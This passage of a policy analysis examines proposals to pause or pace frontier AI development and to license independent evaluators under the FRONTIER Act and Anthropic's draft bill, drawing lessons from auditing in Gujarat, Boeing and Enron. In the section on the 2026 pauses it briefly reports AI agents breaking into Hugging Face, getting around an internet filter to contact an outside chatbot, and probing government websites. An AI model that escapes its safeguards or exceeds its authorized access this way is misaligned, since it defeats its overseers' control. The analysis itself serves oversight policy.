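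Other Democrats have made similar proposals. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan proposes to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington would require developers to promptly report "unsafe" cases of recursive self-improvement. Casar says his bill would halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans." Unlike Khanna's reported test, that wording seems to allow AI to assist human researchers.

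A waiting period before a company could use a new model to develop the next one would be easier to enforce than a rule that depends on judging a model's ability. For a company that finishes a powerful model every 180 days, the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's November outline would lengthen the cycle by at most a third to a half. The actual delay would be shorter because staff could keep working with the previous model. A company could also start the waiting period early by declaring a half-trained version finished, or avoid it by describing the new model as an update of the old one. The law would therefore need to define when a model counts as new, and inspectors would need access to logs of what each AI agent did.

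A complete ban on AI-run research would also stop some safety research. Researchers use AI systems to search for flaws in other AI systems, often because there are too many outputs for people to read. A better rule might limit only the work that makes models more capable, but the same experiment often improves capabilities and helps find flaws.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

The companies paused some of their own training in 2026, which provides a little evidence about how a pause works in practice. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning on hold for longer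 and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI did not need a regulator's approval to restart it.

Anthropic paused some of its training after incidents of its own. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, the company wrote that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practices tasks). Anthropic chose which environments counted as higher-risk, and its other training could continue.

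OpenAI announced a broader stop in late September, covering other training, testing and operation of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, so the company itself would decide when that condition was met.

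These episodes are evidence that a training run can be interrupted. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can stop and continue later without losing much, and OpenAI did this with some of its most valuable work. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders on 3 September, quotes old promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt development if it became unsafe, and says that none of them had taken meaningful steps to back these up. The episodes weaken that claim, because two of the three companies had just paused some training.

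But the pauses are weak evidence that companies would slow down for long without a law. All followed embarrassing security failures, and those of known length lasted weeks. None was an agreement to stop making models more capable. Anthropic had also changed its 2023 promise by then. Semafor reported in February 2026 that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

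A statute could require a developer to stop a defined kind of training after a defined incident, such as a model leaving its test environment, and let the developer restart once an outside inspector had confirmed the fix. The companies have already done most of this voluntarily, so they would find it hard to call the requirement unworkable. It would make training safer but might not slow it much, because a developer with good security might never have to stop.

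### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Amodei's essay

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Amodei said something similar in February, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. In June, Anthropic published a warning about full recursive self-improvement and called on the industry to build a "brake pedal," according to Isidore's *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*.

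The "Pacing the Frontier" letter seems to ask for the same kind of tool. The Office of Rep. Whitesides, apparently quoting it, describes a request for official support for international work on the technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." This is a much smaller request than that of the 2023 open letter, in which more than 1,000 people called for an immediate pause of at least six months, and for a government moratorium if the companies refused. Someone who opposes a pause today could still want the ability to have one later. The risk is that work on the tools becomes a reason to postpone deciding whether to pause.

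In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman promised to match that commitment, and Musk wrote "Dario is right," according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026).

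The commitments covered placing evaluators inside labs, the step that slows a company least. Evaluators can see whether AI systems have taken over the research, but they don't slow it unless somebody has agreed to act on what they find. Coordination among companies would slow the research, but no company can do it alone, and it invites antitrust suits. A few days after the commitments, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and one large company's refusal is enough to make the others nervous.

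A statute would solve much of this problem inside the United States. If every executive would slow down provided the others did, a law that applied to all of them would meet that condition without requiring them to trust their competitors. According to Roll Call, Casar said that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Their objection depends on how far ahead American companies are and whether countries could check each other's compliance.

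### Objections to limits on training

A limit on training does little if nobody can tell whether a company is obeying it. Checking compliance seems manageable for the largest runs within one country. Running about 100,000 chips for a month uses a great deal of electricity, and hundreds of people at the company know what the chips are for. A secret run would be very risky if inspectors had subpoena power and employees faced prison for violations.

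Smaller runs would be harder to find. A run of 10^25 operations needs only about 10,000 chips for a month, and a company could rent them from several providers. Reinforcement learning is even harder to detect, because most of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, which looks much like serving customers. An inspector would need to see the software as well as the power use. These are reasons to set a cap at a level where cheating is difficult, or to put inspectors inside the few companies that matter, but they don't show that a cap can't work.

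Another objection is that limits protect the companies already in the lead. During the Sanders and Casar pause, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling the models they had released, while a challenger with a better model in training would have to stop. The threshold is low enough to affect fairly small companies. At $2 per chip per hour, 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, compared with $140 million for 10^26. A company with a large legal department would also find it much easier to handle charters and development plans.

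The effect on competition depends partly on how the law is designed. A cap on compute takes away the advantage of having the most chips, so smaller companies with clever methods might catch up. The government could also apply stricter rules only to companies with large AI budgets, as the FRONTIER Act does. A full pause is harder to defend on competition grounds because it keeps companies in their current positions.

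A pause could also make the eventual jump in capability larger and less well tested. Under the earlier assumptions, two years of better algorithms would give the first training run after the pause nine times as much effective compute, even on the same chips. If companies had kept building data centers at the assumed rate, they could also use 16 times as much actual compute, for a total increase of 144-fold in one step. Without the pause, they would have reached the same point through several models, and testers could have studied each one. Some dangerous behavior might appear only in the new model, and testers would have had nothing similar to practice on during the pause.

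Supporters can reply that developers would reach that point no sooner, and that evaluators would have had two more years to improve their tests. Irreplaceable, a group campaigning for a halt to all frontier development, argues that a pause would also give Congress time to write good legislation, according to the Associated Press. But a larger jump would be dangerous if the pause ended all at once. The government could avoid most of this problem by raising the compute limit in steps, perhaps threefold each time, and requiring tests before each increase. It would also need to count improvements in algorithms. If those improvements multiplied effective compute by three each year, then after a two-year pause a threefold increase in operations would be a 27-fold increase in effective compute.

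## How would outside evaluators get their authority?

Most of the limits before Congress depend on outside evaluators examining a company's models and reporting to the government. A developer can refuse them access unless a contract or a law requires it to cooperate. Even a law that guarantees access can give evaluators very little power once they have it.

### From advice to a veto

An evaluator's weakest power is to advise, because the developer may ignore the advice and need not tell anyone about it. If the evaluator can also publish its findings, customers, investors and journalists can put pressure on the developer. A right to demand access stops the developer from choosing what the evaluator sees. This matters most for the developer's internal use of its models, which an evaluator can't examine by testing only the public version.

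An evaluator with the power to refer can report a danger to an official who can act on it. A certifier issues a document with legal consequences, such as protection in a lawsuit. The strongest power is a veto, under which the developer can't train, use or release a model until the evaluator agrees.

The order is only approximate, because an evaluator who works inside the company but has no right to publish may learn far more than an outside critic and accomplish less. None of the main US proposals would give a private body a veto, partly because the Constitution may limit how much government power Congress can delegate to one. The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have the power to refer.

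### Which developers would need an IVO

The U.S. House bill requires a developer to retain an IVO if it and its affiliates had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the bill for focusing on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

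A developer needs an IVO only if it meets both conditions, so a company could raise $30 billion from investors, spend it all on a system for its own use, and not need one because it had sold almost nothing. It would also fall outside the tier below if its revenue over the three years stayed at or below $50 million. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework avoids this problem. It would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

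That framework also uses a lower compute threshold, 10^25 operations (Quartz, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, objected that a lower threshold in Anthropic's draft bill could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups. This seems unlikely if the bill keeps the framework's financial tests, since few startups spend $1 billion a year on research.

Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers below the IVO tier would need only an annual compliance audit. The auditor needs no license, but it must have demonstrated competence and no financial interest in the developer. It reports only on whether the company has substantially followed its own safety framework, and it has no duty to refer a danger to the Secretary. The developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents. Companies in the top tier would need both the audit and the IVO.

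### How a company would become an IVO

The new Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. An applicant would then file a plan that lists the benchmarks and methods it would use and explains how it would recommend fixes and check that the developer has made them. The plan would also have to explain how the applicant will keep its methods up to date, name any subcontractors, and describe the technical qualifications of the people doing the work.

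The rules must require the Under Secretary to find, before granting a license, that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of safety. No applicant could meet the second requirement if it were read literally, because an IVO can recommend a fix but can't make the developer carry it out. The Under Secretary would probably read it as a test of the IVO's methods, and Congress could easily reword it to say that.

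The Under Secretary must revoke a license after finding that the plan was materially misleading, that the IVO departed from the plan in a way that impaired its work, or that the IVO had lost its independence. Obsolete methods and failure to meet the IVO's duties under the act are also grounds for revocation. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on granting and revoking licenses.

An IVO would also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the license by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to make it. This gives an IVO a strong reason to record the problems it finds, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness, which might make the serious ones hard to find. Revoking a license might also be hard if only two or three IVOs existed, since it could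 leave a developer without an evaluator.

People harmed in a disaster could rarely sue an IVO that had missed the danger. The bill gives IVOs immunity from claims arising from a catastrophic risk in a model they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the act and its regulations could not be guilty of willful misconduct. One argument for this immunity is that a single lawsuit after a catastrophe could bankrupt any testing firm, and few firms would enter the market without protection. But little besides the threat of losing a license would then keep IVOs careful.

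### What an IVO could do

An IVO could ask for unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff, and the developer would have to provide whatever was reasonably necessary in good time. The developer could impose security rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any material restriction in its report. Refusing access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day, and the IVO could refer the refusal to the Attorney General and to state attorneys general who had opted in.

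The IVO would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response was adequate. By day 30, the developer would send this opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If officials thought the developer had redacted too much, they could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.

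Between regular reports, the IVO must warn the Under Secretary within seven days of concluding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a security incident. A finding of imminent catastrophic risk would trigger the 72-hour referral to the Secretary of Commerce.

The scheme would start slowly. Developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client, and the bill sets no deadline for that first license. If the Under Secretary issued it on day 180, the day the rules were due, developers would have until day 545 to hire an IVO. The first regular report could arrive six months later, about two years after the bill became law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year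 on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were. Its first report would be due after one year, when there might be no completed assessments to study.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The IVO's main job is to judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as enough protection to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. In a simple form, a model passes if

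B > p × H

where B is the value of the expected benefits, p is the probability of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and H is the harm it would do.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $5 billion in benefits but could cause a catastrophe that would kill 10,000 people. US transport regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which would put the harm at $130 billion. The model would pass if the probability of the catastrophe were below 3.8 percent. If the benefits were $50 billion, it would pass at any probability below 38 percent. This reading of the standard would therefore allow a one-in-three chance of 10,000 deaths for a sufficiently useful product, which very few people would call acceptable.

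The test also doesn't account for cheap improvements. If the probability were 1 percent and a $5 million classifier could cut it to 0.1 percent, the classifier would prevent $1.17 billion in expected harm. But the $5 billion model would pass without the classifier, so the IVO would have no clear basis for calling its absence a deficiency.

It isn't obvious who could do this calculation well. Security testers can test whether a model writes working attack code, but estimating the benefits requires economists, and much of the data would come from the developer, which has an interest in a high figure. The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count, whether they include the developer's profits, or whether the IVO should subtract what users would gain anyway from a competitor's model. The probability is the hardest part to estimate. Two competent teams could easily arrive at 1 percent and 10 percent,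 and the $5 billion model would pass on one estimate and fail on the other.

Deciding how many lives to risk for a given benefit is also a political judgment, and officials who answer to voters usually make it. The Food and Drug Administration weighs benefits against risks when it approves a medicine, but it has data from clinical trials. The patients who bear the risk are also usually the ones who hope to get better, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people who had never used the model.

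Some version of the test is still necessary. A rule that demanded zero risk would ban every frontier model, including those that help hospitals find flaws in their software. Congress could keep the weighing of benefits but split the work between the IVO, which would report what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and a public official, who would decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It could also set a maximum probability of harm that applies regardless of the benefits, though someone would still have to estimate that probability.

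### Anthropic's register of evaluators

Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 also requires outside evaluation, but its evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. They would certify their own qualifications, and Commerce could never set standards for them, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

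Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects auditors under these rules to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." This seems right for any developer that sees the audit as a chore. A developer that wanted to impress customers or insurers might pay for a tougher audit, but a law is mainly needed for developers that wouldn't.

According to CNA, evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to Commerce within 72 hours of completing their assessment. On that wording, an evaluator who noticed the danger in the second week of a ten-week assessment might not have to report it for two months. The FRONTIER Act instead starts the 72 hours when the IVO reaches its conclusion.

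The finding would also carry less weight in court. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case to a federal judge, who would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told followers the bill made him "viscerally angry." Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

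The lack of standards is at odds with Anthropic's own *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. On 18 October Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, promised new proposals on evaluators, including measures to stop developers from seeking out the most lenient one, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that by 30 November Amodei was proposing that government agencies or licensed third parties run mandatory tests. His proposal is much closer to the FRONTIER Act, though it is an outline in an essay rather than a drafted licensing clause.

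### State laws

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A developer that used none can comply by saying so.

Two other California bills, as drafted in 2025, would have given outsiders a firmer legal role. Under SB 813, the state attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer sued over an injury could use the certificate as a defense. Certifiers would not need the power to punish anyone, because a developer that failed would lose this protection. But a carelessly issued certificate could prevent people hurt by the model from getting compensation.

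Under AB 1405, auditors would have to enroll with a state agency before doing any AI audit that state law required, and the public could report misconduct. As with Anthropic's register, the government would know who is doing the work, but enrollment is weak evidence that they do it well. Another law would have to grant the power to demand an audit or act on one.

Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement starting in 2028. The developer would presumably hire the auditor, with the state enforcing the law. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, compared with at least every six months under the FRONTIER Act. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI over the Massachusetts proposal.

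The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets the Illinois law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. If the bill became law in July 2027, its compliance audits would begin by July 2028, but developers might not need an IVO until the end of 2028 or later. Congress could avoid a period with weaker checks by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement was in operation.

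### The European Commission's experts

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can do this if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.

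The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that the European Commission chooses the experts, and they work on its behalf. After reviewing their findings, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore order an evaluation of an American company's model that no US agency could order.

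However, the Commission doesn't have to order such an evaluation before each release, so a model could reach millions of Europeans before any outside expert had examined it. An IVO, by contrast, would assess a top-tier developer continuously.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would see the work more closely than most government inspectors do. An outsider with the same access as an employee could read internal documents, watch a training run and talk to a colleague who is worried about a result, and so could notice a problem months before it appeared in a formal report. Anthropic has since begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

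The company chooses these evaluators, and under a voluntary pledge it can also end the arrangement. They have no right to publish their findings or take them to an official unless their contract grants one, and the company decides whether to act. The pledges therefore give evaluators a lot of access but very little authority. Amodei's November outline would legally require embedded evaluators and separately let the government block a model. The two measures would work much better together if the evaluators also had a duty to report what they saw.

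Deep access creates a security risk, because an attacker who can't break into a developer might try its evaluator. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident, but evaluators with access to unreleased models would be more attractive targets. A license could require evaluators to meet the same security standards as the developer.

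| Scheme | Who chooses the evaluator | Strongest power | Who acts on a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer, from licensed bodies | Refer a danger | Secretary of Commerce; attorneys general for violations |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer | Demand access; the developer must publish a redacted report | Attorneys general |
| Anthropic's October draft | Developer, from a register | Refer a danger | Commerce, then a federal judge |
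| California SB 813 (2025 text) | Developer, from designated bodies | Certify | Courts, in injury lawsuits |
| California AB 1405 (2025 text) | Depends on the law requiring the audit | None of its own | Depends on the same law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Presumably the developer | Audit | Presumably the state |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Demand access through the Commission | European Commission |
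| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Access by agreement | Developer |

### Government testers or private ones?

A government laboratory could test models without a client. It could use classified information about real attacks, and its staff could take a bad result directly to officials with the power to act. It could also apply the same tests to every developer's models. Under the FRONTIER Act, two IVOs could use different methods and reach different verdicts on similar models, unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements were fairly detailed.

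The case for private evaluators is that they can move faster and pay more. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, argues that AI changes faster than any law can, so fixed rules won't work, while competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. Private evaluators can also be better funded. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, around seven times what the Commerce Department's testing center gets in a year. Private evaluators may also be harder for a White House to silence, although under the FRONTIER Act an administration could threaten their licenses.

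The government would still need expert officials if it used private evaluators. Someone in the Commerce Department has to decide whether an applicant's plan is adequate, notice when its methods have become obsolete, and understand a referral well enough to act on it within days. An Under Secretary without good technical staff would have to trust the IVOs, and would have trouble distinguishing careful evaluators from those that are only good at writing.

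Obernolte and Trahan seem to have recognized this in their June discussion draft. According to LawAI, the draft would have moved the testing center, then called CAISI, out of the standards institute, authorized $100 million a year for it and put it in charge of the IVOs. The FRONTIER Act gives oversight of the IVOs to the new Under Secretary, and its licensing provisions include no budget. Congress could charge the developers instead. If five companies each spent only the top tier's minimum, an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, $100 million would be 0.6 percent of their combined AI spending.

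A mixed system looks better than relying on IVOs or a government laboratory alone. IVOs could work continuously inside the companies, while a government laboratory repeated a sample of their tests, especially those involving classified information. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order an assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, but another IVO, or even the same one, might carry it out. With its own laboratory, the government could catch a weak IVO before a disaster exposed it.

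Outside review also has more political support than most of the limits discussed so far. Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, named third-party auditing as one of the ideas that both large developers and safety advocates already favor. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants "robust third-party evaluation requirements" among his party's first AI measures in 2027, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. That agreement may break down when legislation is drafted, because a company can support outside evaluation but oppose a license for the evaluator, a right to unredacted records or a duty to report what the records reveal.

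## What keeps a paid evaluator independent?

Under most US proposals for outside evaluation, the developer picks and pays the evaluator. An evaluator that reports serious problems may lose the client, and one with a reputation for leniency may attract new ones. Even honest evaluators may find the favorable reading of ambiguous evidence more convincing when their income depends on the client.

Aircraft inspectors, financial auditors and product-testing laboratories have all faced this conflict of interest. The best evidence on how to reduce it comes from pollution auditors in western India.

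### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to file a yearly report from a private auditor. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure the plant's air and water pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

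Under the existing rules, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

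The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to this audit rule around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

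Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For particulate air pollution, auditors reported 7 percent of plants above the limit, but 59 percent were above it when the readings were repeated. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

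Average pollution at the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

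The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every plant in the new system got it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeated readings do little if auditors still win clients by being lenient, and an auditor could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it. Rotation and the threat of losing a certificate weren't enough, because Gujarat already had both.

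### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. Boeing selected and paid these "authorized representatives," and the FAA was supposed to supervise them. The Department of Transportation's inspector general describes the FAA's historical safety record as excellent. But two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings caused new flight-control software to push the planes' noses down repeatedly.

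By then, Boeing was certifying 96 percent of the aircraft's parts itself, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wrote this proposal for auditing AI companies with researchers from about two dozen other organizations. The paper also cites internal surveys in which 39 percent of the representatives perceived undue pressure from management and 29 percent feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. In some cases in 2016, a representative raised a concern inside Boeing but didn't pass it on to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler's report on the House investigation.

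Making the representatives more independent might not have been enough. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing," according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the new software, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that even after the crashes, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted when that software failed.

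Congress responded in 2020 by limiting self-certification of safety-critical systems, protecting whistleblowers and requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf, but it did not end delegation.

Boeing's representatives most resemble the internal teams that companies promised in the White House Accord. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would be more separate from the company. The developer also couldn't hide a formal finding from the government, which would get the same report. But the new Under Secretary could repeat the FAA's other mistake by accepting reports that the department's staff don't understand.

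### Financial audits before and after Enron

American public companies have long chosen and paid their own auditors. Before 2002, the reviewers of an auditor's work were mostly other accounting firms. Enron, an energy company that hid huge debts, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other services. Arthur Andersen would have risked losing both payments if it had audited Enron strictly.

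After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. It also restricted the consulting that auditors can sell to companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from executives to a committee of independent directors. The partner in charge of an audit must step aside after five years, but the company can keep the same firm. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified for mandatory rotation of firms, which Congress did not adopt.

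The company still pays the auditor, and problems remain common. In 2023 the board's inspectors judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so this isn't the rate for all audits. Without the inspections, nobody would know about these failures.

Auditors have also cheated on the inspections meant to check their work. Current and former board employees helped people at KPMG obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG staff reworked some of the files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the resulting charges and charges that employees had cheated on training exams. The repeat visits in Gujarat were unannounced, and an AI regulator would need to guard its list of planned checks at least as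 carefully.

### OSHA's testing laboratories

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires many electrical products in American workplaces to be approved by a private laboratory that OSHA recognizes. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, but the laboratory must be independent of the manufacturers whose products it tests. OSHA reviews each laboratory before recognizing it and audits it afterwards. The laboratory must also inspect factories, so a company can't send in one carefully made sample and then sell something worse.

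OSHA's rules originally named only two testing organizations, Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and Factory Mutual. In 1988 OSHA opened the market to any laboratory that met its requirements. This system seems to have avoided a failure on the scale of Enron or the 737 MAX, although nobody has tested it with a randomized trial.

Several things may explain why this arrangement has held up despite the conflict of interest. The laboratories test against detailed written standards, so one that passed a bad product could not easily call the result a matter of judgment. They also have thousands of customers and can afford to lose one. Brundage and colleagues report that UL's mark alone goes on 22 billion products a year. The mark would be worth much less if buyers stopped trusting it. An electrical fault also tends to show up as a fire or a shock, which can lead investigators back to the laboratory.

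### Comparing the remedies

| Design choice | Gujarat trial | US financial audits | FRONTIER Act, IVO | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Random | Company's independent directors | Developer | Developer |
| Source of payment | Central pool | Company | Developer | Developer |
| Repeat checks | 20 percent of readings, unannounced | Regular inspections of selected audits | When the Under Secretary orders one | Not reported |
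| Rotation | New random draw each year | Lead partner, after five years | None in the bill | Not reported |
| Pay that depends on results | Bonus for accuracy | Banned | Left to regulation | Banned |
| Penalty for bad work | Lower pay; possible loss of certificate | Fines, lawsuits, loss of registration | Loss of license; almost no lawsuits | Not reported |

Anthropic's ban on outcome-based pay would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report. Brundage and colleagues support such a ban but consider it insufficient, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favorable findings. Even a nonprofit that charges nothing and is funded by donations can face this pressure, because it can't do its work if a developer stops letting it see new models.

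The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, sets stricter independence requirements for the yearly compliance audit than for IVOs, even though the audit is the weaker form of review. For the audit, it bans payment based on results and forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other. Its section on IVOs contains neither ban. Instead, the Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest, make IVOs report their funding sources and revenue, and require them to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. These rules could be stricter than the ones for compliance audits, but a future Under Secretary could also weaken them. Congress could apply the same two bans to IVOs.

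The bigger omission is a rule to stop the developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one. Assigning IVOs at random would prevent this, and would also stop officials from sending a friendly evaluator to a politically favored company and a hostile one to a rival. Developers could reasonably object that the draw might give them an evaluator without the right expertise, so the government could draw only from IVOs that had shown they could evaluate the company's main risks.

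Pooled payment fits well with random assignment. Congress could fund the pool with the same kind of small charge on developers that could fund a government laboratory. Brundage and colleagues also discuss having insurers pay, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But that incentive stops at the policy limit. An insurer that owes at most $1 billion has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $10 billion or $100 billion. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one payment model, but they wanted progress toward alternatives by the end of 2026. In early December, neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft included an alternative.

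The FRONTIER Act allows repeat checks but does not require the Under Secretary to order any, so an IVO might work for years without a second team looking at its findings. Requiring a different team to recheck a random share of each IVO's findings would bring the bill much closer to the Gujarat system.

Lawsuits could also encourage care, but the bill mostly rules them out for IVOs. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors may need some protection, but only if they follow established best practices. They also warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. Still, the threat of lawsuits does not guarantee honesty, since it did not keep Arthur Andersen honest.

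### An overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit, modeled on the accounting board, to supervise the evaluators. It would inspect audits and could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval over its standards. As a private body, it could pay more than a federal agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Several governments could appoint its directors, many of whom would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

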